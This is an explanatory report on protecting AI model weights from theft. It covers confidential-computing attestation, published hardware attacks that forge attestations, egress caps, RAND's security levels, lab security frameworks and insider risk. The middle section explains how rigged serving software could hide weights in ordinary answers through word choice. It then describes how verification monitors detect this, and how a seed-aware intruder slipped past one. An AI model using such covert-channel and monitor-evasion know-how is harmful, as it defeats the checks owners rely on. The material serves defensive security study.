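1. A confidential virtual machine starts in the rented cloud. A small program inside it, the attestation agent, contacts the firm's key broker, a server that hands out keys.
2. The agent collects signed reports from the processor and the GPU and sends them to the broker.
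3. The broker forwards the reports to an attestation service.
4. The attestation service checks the reports against the firm's policy. It compares the measurements, which are short fingerprints of the software, with a list of known-good values. It may pass the GPU's report to NVIDIA for checking.
5. If everything matches, the broker sends the agent a token for this session.
6. The agent uses the token to request the data key. The broker fetches the key and sends it to the virtual machine over a secure channel.
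7. The serving software decrypts the weights inside the protected memory and loads them.

Changing one line of the serving software changes its fingerprint, and the machine then gets no key. An administrator at the cloud provider therefore can't steal the weights by adding a line that saves a copy. The broker has to be outside that administrator's reach, because if the provider's staff could edit the list of known-good values, they could approve their own software. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that operators who can't log in to a customer's machines can usually still duplicate machines or change security policies through an administrative interface.

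An attestation identifies the software but does not show whether it is secure. If the firm approves a version with a command line, Dana can still copy the weights from a machine that passes every check. NVIDIA says its design does not protect against flaws in the application or an operator shutting the machine down. It also does not protect connections between applications, so applications must set up their own secure channels.

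Who can read the weights thus depends on where they are and on what kind of machine they run.

| Who | In storage | In transit | In use, ordinary virtual machine | In use, trusted execution environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider's operators | Only if they can use the master key | No | Yes | Not by design, but researchers have found ways |
| The firm's own administrator | Only with permission to unlock the data key | No | Yes | Only if the approved software offers a way in |
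| Processor maker | No | No | Not normally | Potentially, by signing false reports or rogue firmware |
| Attacker with physical access | Gets the encrypted file | Gets encrypted traffic | Yes, with suitable equipment | Not by design, but cheap devices have worked |

### Attacks with a hand on the machine

In 2025 and 2026, researchers published a series of attacks on this hardware. Several need an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between the processor and a memory module. One of these attacks, Battering RAM, let researchers access protected data on Intel machines and plant back doors on AMD machines, The Hacker News (2025) reported. It worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory.

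Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extended such attacks to DDR5, the type of memory in current servers. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment at around $170,000, but they built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron. The device only observes memory traffic, but it can still reveal secrets because server processors encrypt memory deterministically. The same data at the same address always produces the same scrambled result, so an observer can recognise repeats. The team extracted the secret key behind the attestations of a fully updated Intel machine. They could then sign false reports for any machine, and they passed NVIDIA's attestation while running AI workloads with no protection.

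For a model owner, a forged attestation is worse than a single leak from memory. Because the forgery has a valid signature and the right fingerprint, the broker sends the data key to a machine the thief controls, and the log records an ordinary, successful key release.

In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, described a $159 device that silently discards selected writes to memory, so the processor goes on reading old data. The old data still decrypts correctly, and the processor cannot check whether it is current. On Intel's TDX, the team could switch a victim's virtual machine into debugging mode, copy its memory in readable form and then restore the original state without leaving a trace. They could also forge an attestation for a machine of their own. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026)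 notes that reading a victim's memory and enabling its debugging mode worked only in TDX's default mode, while the forged attestation also worked in the stricter optional mode.

The attacker needs control of the host's software and brief, one-time physical access to install the device. De Meulemeester and colleagues write that an attacker could get this access through data-centre staff, tampering during delivery or government compulsion.

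Chip makers say their products were never meant to withstand such physical attacks. After Battering RAM and a related attack, Intel (2025) told customers that its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality and no protection against replayed data when the attacker has physical access. It did not plan to list the attacks as vulnerabilities, and it kept this position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD likewise declined to issue a fix for a physical attack (*SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*), although it announced updates against another as an extra precaution (*SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*). Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update, and they expect interposer attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

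Pattern Labs and Anthropic report that RAND strongly recommends confidential computing for models that need RAND's two highest security levels, provided the hardware includes protection against physical attacks. But Intel and AMD exclude such attacks from their security guarantees. Until that changes, the model's owner has to know where the machine is and who has physical access to it. Intel gives the same advice, and Chuang and colleagues suggest releasing keys only to particular processors in places known to be secure.

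### Attacks from the provider's own software

A trusted execution environment is supposed to keep out the cloud provider's software, so attacks that need no physical access are more embarrassing for the chip makers. Most of the 2026 examples concern AMD. In January, a German team disclosed StackWarp, which lets a malicious host run its own code inside a confidential virtual machine, according to The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing*.

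In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) then interfered with how an AMD server routes memory traffic during startup. The chip's security processor reported that protection was on even though the table behind it had never been set up properly. This let the host read and change the memory of any confidential virtual machine and forge attestations. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports a 100 per cent success rate. AMD learned of the flaw in August 2025 and published guidance in April 2026, with patches for three generations of processor.

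Two more attacks, Mior and Skyfall, became public in November 2026. Mior achieves much the same results as Fabricked in a different way. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), it succeeded in all 1,000 attempts on the one AMD chip tested. It requires control of the hypervisor and the server's start-up firmware, plus a device such as a graphics card. Skyfall requires control of the hypervisor and reads data that a confidential virtual machine has left behind in the processor. *SKYFALL* attributes this leak partly to gaps in AMD's fixes for earlier flaws. The Skyfall team recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine they had modified to pause at the right moment. In a real attack, they say, the hypervisor could step through the machine's work until the key appeared.

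AMD treats these as flaws to repair. Its processor fixes are dated 12 August, but it planned to give server makers the platform firmware only in November for Skyfall and December for Mior. Each server maker then has to release an update, and each cloud provider has to install it. The refrigeration firm should ask its provider which updates are installed and have its key broker refuse machines that report old firmware.

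Attestation also has a weakness that attackers can exploit without breaking a chip. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and others studied attested TLS, a protocol that combines an attestation with an encrypted connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that an attacker can divert the connection so that a client checks a genuine server and then encrypts its data to a malicious one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

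The hardware is still useful. An operator who controls the hypervisor can read the weights in an ordinary virtual machine whenever he likes, and Mior points out that its attack gives him nothing new there. When the hardware protects the weights, he needs either an unpatched flaw and considerable skill, or brief unsupervised access to the server. That is enough to stop a curious administrator, but it is weak protection against a provider determined to obtain the model.

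### Weights on a customer's machines

Some customers insist on running a model on machines they control, for example because the law requires their data to stay in the country. The model's owner then has to send the weights to machines it doesn't control. In September 2026, OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released an open standard for this case called the Weight Custody Manifest. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique says the standard "protects the model from the customer". The owner signs a set of conditions, and the weights stay encrypted until the receiving machine proves that it meets them.

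*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how a key broker checks a customer's machine before giving it the data key. The machine first requests a single-use challenge from the broker. Its hardware then signs a report that ties together the challenge, the fingerprint of the running software and a temporary key for this launch. The broker checks the signatures, confirms that the report is fresh and that nobody has revoked the certificates, and then seals the data key so that only this launch can open it. Because the challenge works only once, a customer can't reuse an old report.

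OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers at two cloud providers. The public demonstration proves much less, because it runs the broker and the customer's side as one ordinary program, with invented evidence and a placeholder key. The accompanying test suite has 91 checks, all on the protocol's logic, and does not verify GPU signatures. A developer whose code passes all 91 still has to test the hardware that will run the model.

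A valid signature looks the same whether it comes from a genuine chip or from someone who has extracted the chip's secret key. OPAQUE acknowledges the research on physical attacks and does not claim to have solved the problem. Yet the standard is meant for machines in the customer's own building, where the customer can take as long as it likes to attack them with an interposer. The model's owner can later withdraw permission by refusing the next key, but this does not erase weights that a dishonest customer has already copied. The standard therefore suits customers who would risk their reputation and a contract by stealing the model.

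### How fast the weights can leave

Suppose that an attacker gets past all of this and controls the machine that runs the model. The weights still have to travel to the attacker, and the owner can slow them down with an egress limit, a cap on how much data may leave the vault in a given time. The calculation is simple:

time to leave = size of the weights ÷ permitted rate

A model with one trillion weights at one byte each takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it out at 1 gigabit per second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At 1 megabit per second it takes about 93 days, which gives the owner's staff time to notice and stop the transfer.

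The cap cannot be lower than the amount of data the model legitimately sends its users. A token of English text is about 4 bytes, so a service that emits 100 million tokens a day sends 0.4 gigabytes. With the cap set at exactly that amount, stealing a 1-terabyte model would take 2,500 days, or nearly seven years. A service that emits a trillion tokens a day sends 4 terabytes, so under a cap of that size the same model could be stolen in six hours. A vault with few users can therefore have a far tighter cap than a popular chatbot holding the same model, which protects the weights whether or not those users are honest.

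The refrigeration firm has perhaps 300 technicians and contractors, who each ask 20 questions a day and get answers of 300 tokens. Together, the answers total 1.8 million tokens, or 7.2 megabytes, a day. At that rate, copying out the 16-gigabyte model would take about six years, but copying out the 80-megabyte add-on would take 11 days. The cap also has to allow for extra questions during a July heatwave. If the firm sets it at three times the normal volume, the add-on could be copied out in less than four days.

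Compression weakens the cap too. A thief who rounds each weight of the 1-terabyte model from eight bits to four loses some quality but halves the file, so the theft takes 1,250 days instead of 2,500. The calculation should use the smallest version that a rival would still want, which may be much smaller than the file in the vault.

The limit also has to cover all outgoing data, including logs, backups and software updates, and apply to the combined total from all machines. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 10,000 compromised servers that each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights. A separate gateway should count the outgoing data, since an attacker who controls the model's own machine could switch off a limit that runs there.

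### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

If the cap leaves only the answers as a way out, an attacker can hide the weights in them. A language model often has two or more words that would fit equally well, so rigged software could write "fault" to send a 0 and "problem" to send a 1. The text would read normally, whereas rows of numbers would be easy to spot. An accomplice posing as a customer could then collect the answers and decode them.

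Rinberg and colleagues looked for a way to detect this. A model normally calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software then picks one using random numbers. The same starting value, or seed, always produces the same random numbers, so a second, trusted server can repeat the calculation with that seed and check whether it gets the same tokens. Checking an answer takes less computing time than producing it, because a model can process a finished text much faster than it can write one. The second server also has a copy of the weights, so it needs the same protection as the first.

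Even innocent answers don't always match, because GPUs round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. When two tokens are almost tied, that can change which one the model picks. Rinberg and colleagues estimated which differences could have an innocent cause. On a model with 30 billion weights, their detector cut the information that an attacker could hide to less than 0.5 per cent, which slows a theft at least 200-fold. Stealing a 1-terabyte model through 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

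Their method classifies single tokens and leaves open how to combine the evidence over time. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found that this choice matters a great deal. In their tests on four models, between 41 and 87 per cent of innocent answers contained at least one mismatch. When they raised an alarm at the first token the earlier method classed as dangerous, every innocent stream of answers triggered it, but one of the two kinds of attack never did.

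They replaced the single alarm with a running score. The score starts at 1, and after each answer the monitor multiplies it by

1 + λ × (A − q)

Here A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, q is a cautious estimate of how often innocent answers contain one, and λ sets how strongly the monitor reacts. With q = 0.1 and λ = 2, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 2.8 and a clean one by 0.8. On innocent traffic these effects cancel out on average. If half the answers are suspicious, the score reaches about 283 after 14 answers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues average seven such scores, each with a different definition of "suspicious", and sound the alarm at 200. If traffic stays similar to the calibration traffic, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 per cent, however long the monitor runs.

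The score caught every simulated attack by an intruder who did not know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. An intruder who knows the seed is harder to catch if they hide data only where two tokens are nearly tied. On one of the four models, such an intruder sent about 0.03 bits per token for 250 answers without being detected.

At 0.03 bits per token, leaking 1 terabyte takes about 267 trillion tokens. A service that emits a trillion tokens a day would leak the model in 267 days, and one that emits 100 million a day would take more than 7,000 years. For the refrigeration firm's add-on, the time needed to leak it rises from 11 days to about 32 years. The method fixes the cap's main weakness for small models, as long as someone runs it.

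A limit on hidden data cannot protect very small secrets, as Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge. The 256-bit data key would fit into about 8,500 tokens, fewer than 30 of the firm's answers, and an attacker who has already copied the encrypted backup needs only that key to decrypt it. The serving software should therefore delete the key from memory as soon as it has loaded the weights, and the firm should also restrict access to encrypted copies. The limit does not stop distillation either.

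### Simpler places to keep a model

Most companies don't need everything described here, and a firm with three engineers could hardly run it. The nearest alternative is a private network at an ordinary cloud provider, closed to the internet, with encrypted storage and a key management service. The provider's most privileged staff could in principle read the model in memory, though how likely that is depends on the provider. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite the Nitro System from Amazon Web Services (AWS), which is designed to give operators no access at all. AWS includes this in its terms of service, and an outside party has examined it. A customer can benefit from this without running its own key broker.

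The firm could also buy its own server. The model fits on a single GPU, so the cost would be modest, and no cloud provider would be involved. But a locked room in a repair company's office is easier to enter than a data centre, and the same three engineers would have to install patches, watch the logs and replace broken parts. They would also have physical access to the machine, which they would not have with a rented cloud server. For many small firms, moving the model in-house replaces a small risk from the provider with a larger one from burglars, neglect and their own staff.

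The third choice is to let an AI vendor host the model. The firm uploads its repair records, the vendor fine-tunes a model on them, and the engineers use the result through an API. If the vendor offers no way to download the weights, the engineers can run the model but can't copy it, and the firm doesn't have to build that restriction itself. But the firm has to trust the vendor with both the model and the records, and it can't easily move to a competitor. It can enforce the vendor's contractual promises only if it finds out that the vendor has broken them.

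For the refrigeration firm, a private network with encrypted storage, tight control of the keys and a cap on outgoing data is probably the best value. If its provider offers confidential virtual machines for a small surcharge, they are worth adding, though they slow the model down somewhat. The full vault makes more sense for a company whose weights cost hundreds of millions of dollars and must run in buildings it doesn't own.

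## How strong the protection must be against different attackers

How much protection a company needs depends on who is likely to want its model and how capable they are. A private network with tightly controlled keys will stop a thief who tries leaked passwords on hundreds of companies, but probably not a foreign intelligence service. AI companies and their critics mostly discuss this using a scale from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. The scale divides attackers into five classes and describes a level of security to match each.

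### How RAND made the scale

RAND's team, led by Sella Nevo, interviewed 32 experts. Twelve came from government national security work or the security industry, 18 worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and two specialised in insider threats. From the interviews and published cases, the team compiled 38 ways to steal a model's weights, which it calls attack vectors. An attack made the list if the team found a real example, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts knew of cases that had never become public. The 38 fall into nine categories:

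- running unauthorised code, usually through a flaw in software
- using stolen, guessed or exposed credentials
- breaking the access control system itself
- going around it, for example through a forgotten backup
- attacks specific to AI, such as extraction and distillation
- reaching isolated networks, wiretapping, or reading signals that leak from hardware
- physical access, from a planted device to an armed break-in
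- tampering with suppliers' products or software
- bribery, extortion and planted job applicants

Zero trust mainly addresses credentials and access control. It does little to stop a burglar or a bribed engineer who uses only the access she has been granted. RAND stresses that extra spending on defenses against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in defenses against another.

The five classes of attacker, called operational capacities, range from amateurs to the top operations of the most powerful states. Each class can do everything the weaker ones can. The experts scored how feasible each attack is for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each score is their estimate of how likely a single operation by the most capable attacker in the class is to succeed against an average technology company with only basic protection. An attack succeeds if it gets the attacker closer to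 the weights, though reaching them may still take several more steps.

A low score is therefore less reassuring if many people want the model. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

The scores largely determine which defences belong to which level. A defence enters at the lowest level whose class of attacker scores above 1. If the experts had given planted job applicants a 1 for amateurs and opportunists but a 3 for crime syndicates, defences against such applicants would start at the third level. The team adjusted the result in further rounds with the experts, partly to add backup defences.

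RAND describes the scores as a "center of mass" of expert opinion, and most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers but disagreed widely about state attackers, break-ins and signals leaking from hardware. They also agreed that nobody knew much about the attacks specific to AI.

RAND warns that the estimates may be too low. Many of the national security experts said the public never hears about the vast majority of major state operations they know of. Cost estimates can also mislead. A tool for breaking into a web browser might cost $500,000 to develop, but a state that already has one can reuse it for very little.

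The scores also date from 2024, and AI models have since become much better at finding flaws in software. In the 2025 policy proposal *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI to make attackers with fewer resources more capable. A company that chose its security level based on what criminals could do in 2024 should check whether they can now do more.

### The five levels

Each security level (SL) includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND links four of the five levels to stages of the Zero Trust Maturity Model, a scale from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) that runs from "Traditional" through "Initial" and "Advanced" to "Optimal". The table lists a few measures that distinguish each level.

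| Level | Attackers it should stop | Zero-trust and access measures | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try the same attack on everyone | Least privilege; access logs; CISA's "Traditional" stage | Basic security training; an ordinary cloud data centre |
| SL2 | Professionals who make an opportunistic or moderate effort | Hardware security keys for sensitive actions; "Initial" stage | Weights on servers only; mandatory outside reviews |
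| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Approval by several people; interfaces that make copying hard; "Advanced" stage | An insider threat programme; security checks on the whole supply chain |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | "Optimal" stage | Output limits built into hardware; encryption in use; vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervised access for everyone; no way to recover lost keys | A completely isolated network; hardware and software only from the company itself or an extremely reliable source |

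CISA's scale only goes up to SL4, so a company at its highest stage needs other sources for most of the extra protection SL5 requires. It needs isolation, guards, trustworthy suppliers and hardware that enforces rules without relying on software. RAND also calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because a state may have a secret way through any one of them.

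The experts agreed on SL1 and SL2, and roughly on SL3, but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 was already enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the company cut the number of people with access, perhaps to the low tens. Others called this unnecessary or unworkable. They also disagreed about egress limits, which supporters considered a powerful defence that would barely affect legitimate use. Critics thought the limits would harm legitimate use and still not work.

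The levels cover only the theft of weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues proposed a parallel set for algorithmic insights in July 2026.

### The level a repair company can reach

The refrigeration firm gets much of SL1 by renting from a reputable cloud provider and turning on the standard protections. SL2 is a realistic goal. To reach it, the firm would keep its weights only on servers, store its keys in a key management service, give the engineers hardware keys, install patches quickly and pay for an outside review. The hardest requirement is probably having qualified security staff available at all times. The firm has only one security administrator, so it would have to buy this coverage from a specialist company.

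Meeting SL3 in full is not feasible, because it requires an elite outside team to attack the system with access to its design and code, regular searches of the premises for hidden devices, and security staff who have dealt with state-backed groups. For comparison, Anthropic had 5.2 per cent of its employees in security and related roles when it introduced its own third-level standard in 2025, which would be 21 people in an organisation of 400.

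SL2 should be enough against criminals who scan the internet for unpatched servers or buy stolen passwords. It is not enough against a rival who pays skilled intruders to spend months trying to break in, and it does not cover insiders like Dana and her colleagues. RAND leaves insiders out of the threat model for SL2, though it calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

The firm's table of access rights already fills part of this gap, because it includes two measures from SL3: engineers can run the model but not copy it, and two other people must approve any exception. These measures are cheap for a company with three engineers and protect against the people most likely to take the model, which justifies adopting them early even though RAND generally advises organisations to finish one level before spending on the next.

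RAND's scale also assumes models of several terabytes, so the same measures protect the firm's small add-on less well. A state could easily break in, but it has little reason to steal a model that diagnoses freezer faults.

### Anthropic's standard and its limits

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the security the company introduced in May 2025 with its model Claude Opus 4. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), Anthropic's own standard, is meant to stop criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary insiders and untargeted state attacks. It is not meant to stop attacks by states that single out Anthropic, or by about ten other groups with comparable means.

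Anthropic added more than 100 controls. Anyone who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Staff devices run only approved software. Anthropic called its limits on outbound data preliminary and expected to lower them until a thief could hardly remove the weights unnoticed.

ASL-3 is weaker than RAND's SL3 in one important respect, because it does not require protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic defines these as people who have standing access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. That definition would include all three refrigeration engineers and anyone else whom a vault admits.

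In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy behind the standard. The old version committed the company to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it had achieved ASL-3 alone and at reasonable cost, but that higher levels might prove impossible without collective action, citing RAND's view of SL5 as an example.

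Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version of 8 July 2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic itself plans to maintain or improve ASL-3. The policy includes security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 only in its recommendations for the industry, for models that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate the work of large research teams. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

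That argument may justify continuing to develop models, but it does not make the weights safer. In its public roadmap, Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could automate such research as soon as early 2027. The company may therefore reach the point at which it recommends SL4 for everyone without having committed to SL4 itself. It aims to make a broad set of security improvements by July 2027.

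The most recent self-assessment is Anthropic's, from August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on it, reports Anthropic's statement that no frontier developer, itself included, can stop states that use new chains of unknown software flaws. Sophisticated insiders also remain out of scope.

Anthropic listed ten controls, including two-person approval, device checks, hourly renewal of privileged logins, segmented networks and limits on outbound traffic. Nearly all follow from zero trust and least privilege. Even with all ten in place, the company does not claim protection against a targeted state attack. Outsiders can't tell how well the controls work, because the public version redacts caveats on six of them without identifying which six.

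Suppliers are another weak point, which is why, under RAND's SL3, they should be as secure as the company itself. In April 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, contractors at Anthropic's data-labeling suppliers exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained an API key. For about two weeks, the contractors could use it to reach models including the restricted Mythos Preview. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody accessed the weights.

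### Other companies, the EU and outside estimates

Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels directly. Nevo criticised it in 2025 for planning only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, since SL2 does not stop crime syndicates or insiders. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reports that the company's September 2025 revision of its framework set SL4, the highest level in the framework, for models that can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI.

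The current version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, 3.1, dates from 17 April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, says this version raises the standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. As written, this answers much of Nevo's criticism. But the framework describes what Google DeepMind intends to do for models with certain abilities, and the analysis notes that it still relies on the company's own judgement, with little external accountability.

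Nevo was harsher about OpenAI. In 2025, he read its framework as making no commitment to any concrete security measure or benchmark, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers some discretion over how strong their protection must be. According to a November 2025 sample framework by METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, the code's first commitment is to adopt a "state-of-the-art" safety and security framework, which the code defines as going beyond best practice. METR wrote the sample to show how a developer might meet the code and a Californian law. An undated version by METR sets RAND's SL3 as the minimum level of security, while in the summary of the August 2025 version by METR (2025), measures "must be robust". An auditor can check a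 developer's security against the list of measures for SL3, but would need a further definition of "robust" to check whether a developer has met that requirement.

Outside estimates are close to what the companies say. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI on 30 May 2025, Lisa Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading laboratories were somewhere between finishing SL2 and solidly reaching SL3. A few advanced ones might have had some SL4 measures, and some were much further behind. Thiergart co-leads a group that works with the laboratories on security, and she presented this as her own estimate. She also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, which breaks one of RAND's rules for SL2.

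*AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, an undated analysis, likewise puts most laboratories at SL2 or SL3. Both estimates suggest that by the mid-2020s the leading laboratories had reasonable protection against criminals but not against a state that made stealing their weights a priority. Anthropic's August 2026 statement indicates that this had not changed.

### Preparing for the highest level

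Thiergart's group, the SL5 Task Force, is a non-profit effort founded in March 2025. It aims to give laboratories the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so that a company that decides it needs that level can switch to it within six months. The group published a first draft of its standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed but do not necessarily endorse every requirement.

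The draft assumes an attack comparable to the work of 1,000 people over several years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and knowledge years ahead of the public's. It focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

A laboratory would do its research on a network with no outside connection. Inside that network, smaller areas called weight enclaves would hold the most valuable models. Only tested and digitally signed code could run there, and a physical limit on outgoing data would apply even if every other defence failed. Entrances would have double doors that admit one person at a time. People with unescorted access would need the highest of five grades of staff vetting and would work in pairs.

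Laboratories may want to train one model in several data centres, which have to exchange large updates. If an update exceeded the limit on outgoing data, staff would have to carry it between sites on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may rule out such training. They have not settled whether any long-distance connection can withstand an attack by a state, even with two encryption devices from different suppliers.

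Chips are a further obstacle. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that protect a model even when an attacker controls the main processor or has physical possession of the hardware. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips fall short in both cases. A new chip takes years to design, so laboratories must ask for these protections long before they need them.

### Whether a company can get there alone

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Thiergart agrees that SL5, unlike the lower levels, needs industry and government to work together.

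Much of the disagreement is about employees. A foreign service can plant an employee or pressure one, and a private company has limited means of detecting this. Thiergart and colleagues designed their five grades of vetting, which include interviews with employees and their referees, as the best a private company can do without government clearances, but they leave open whether that is enough. Nevo wants US agencies to develop the screening, which may require exceptions to employment law.

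Government security methods could also do harm. Thiergart considers US security clearances too slow for the AI industry, which employs many foreigners in positions that are hard to fill. She also thinks that restricting access to information as strictly as secret government programmes do would reduce productivity too much, and that few engineers would move to a remote desert site. She therefore wants the laboratories to use the state's knowledge and resources, but with new procedures that suit them.

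Nevo's proposal for securing buildings goes furthest. He argues that no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a determined, highly capable state. He proposes data centres that the government would own and run in partnership with companies, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The first would be small pilot sites that run models but don't train them from scratch.

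He thinks companies will not pay for this themselves, because they bear only part of the harm from a theft and fall behind if they spend more on security than their rivals. He adds that developing the tools does not slow research, since nobody has to use them until the need arises. That is true of development, but using the tools would still slow a laboratory's research.

It is unclear how much such strong protection would reduce productivity. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By 19 October it had built prototype environments with extreme security and run real workloads in them to test the loss of productivity, but its public update gives no figure for that loss. It also planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. The company had not focused on bringing physical security to the same standard. The experiment makes isolation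 look more practical than it did in May, but it covers only part of SL5.

The task force's design would slow some kinds of research more than others. Many experiments could run on the wider isolated network with fewer restrictions. Training, fine-tuning and studying the inner workings of the most valuable models would take place in the enclaves. All code there must be tested and signed before it runs, so an engineer who now tries ten small changes in an afternoon might manage two.

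The sceptics RAND interviewed would say that even this would only delay attackers. Thiergart partly agrees. She thinks SL5 is still achievable, but also sees value in making attacks much more expensive.

Selling access to a model at SL5 is harder still, because customers' requests have to come from the internet. RAND exempts models in commercial use from complete isolation and calls for research into devices that could serve customers at SL5. Thiergart lists as an open question whether a laboratory at SL5 could run models for users at all. For now, a company that wanted the highest protection for its best model would probably have to keep that model for its own research and sell access to a less valuable one.

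## What authorised people can take with them

A laboratory at the highest security level still has to let some people work on its models. Premise 3 is that these people will neither take the model nor lose it. An engineer can make this premise false deliberately, by copying files before she resigns, or accidentally, by typing her password into a fake login page or talking too freely at a conference.

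A company can limit who opens a file, and its logs may show where the file went, but it cannot log what an engineer remembers. This know-how also counts against premise 1, which requires the model's value to lie in something the company can store.

### Why fewer users help

Assume that each person with access has the same small chance, p, of leaking the model in a given year, and that one person's behaviour has no bearing on another's. The chance that none of n people leaks it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is

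1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.1 per cent, this comes to about 63 per cent a year with 1,000 people, about 5 per cent with 50, and 0.3 per cent with the refrigeration firm's three engineers.

A company has to do this calculation separately for each asset. Technicians look up old jobs on their phones, so perhaps 200 of the firm's employees can read the repair records, which gives 18 per cent a year. For the weights, only people who could copy them count. Separating the right to run the model from the right to copy it therefore also reduces n, without anyone losing the use of the model.

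The figure of 0.1 per cent is only an illustration, and the assumption of independence is doubtful. People often leave a company in groups because of the same quarrel, takeover or recruiter. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* mentions eight employees of the AI developer xAI who left for OpenAI around the same time. Changing jobs is not leaking, but any risks these eight posed were probably not independent.

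Suppose, as an extreme case, that nobody leaks anything in normal years, but that one year in 100 brings a crisis in which each person has a 10 per cent chance of leaking. The average for each person is still 0.1 per cent a year. But the yearly chance of at least one leak is about 1 per cent whether 1,000 people have access or 50, because in a crisis at least one of the 50 will almost certainly leak. Removing the other 950 people therefore barely reduces the risk. Real companies fall somewhere between this case and the one the formula assumes, so a smaller circle helps less than the formula suggests.

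The people who keep their access also tend to be senior, to know the most and to get the most calls from recruiters, and a foreign intelligence service would approach them first. If each of the remaining 50 has a 1 per cent chance of leaking, the chance that at least one of them does is back up to about 40 per cent.

### Two engineers and their files

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software to make GPUs more efficient at machine learning, according to Tech Newsday's *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China-linked startups* (2026). According to the trial evidence summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described the chips, network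 cards and software that Google's data centres use to train and run large models. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. The judge later threw out the espionage counts but upheld the theft verdict (The Standard, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*). On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

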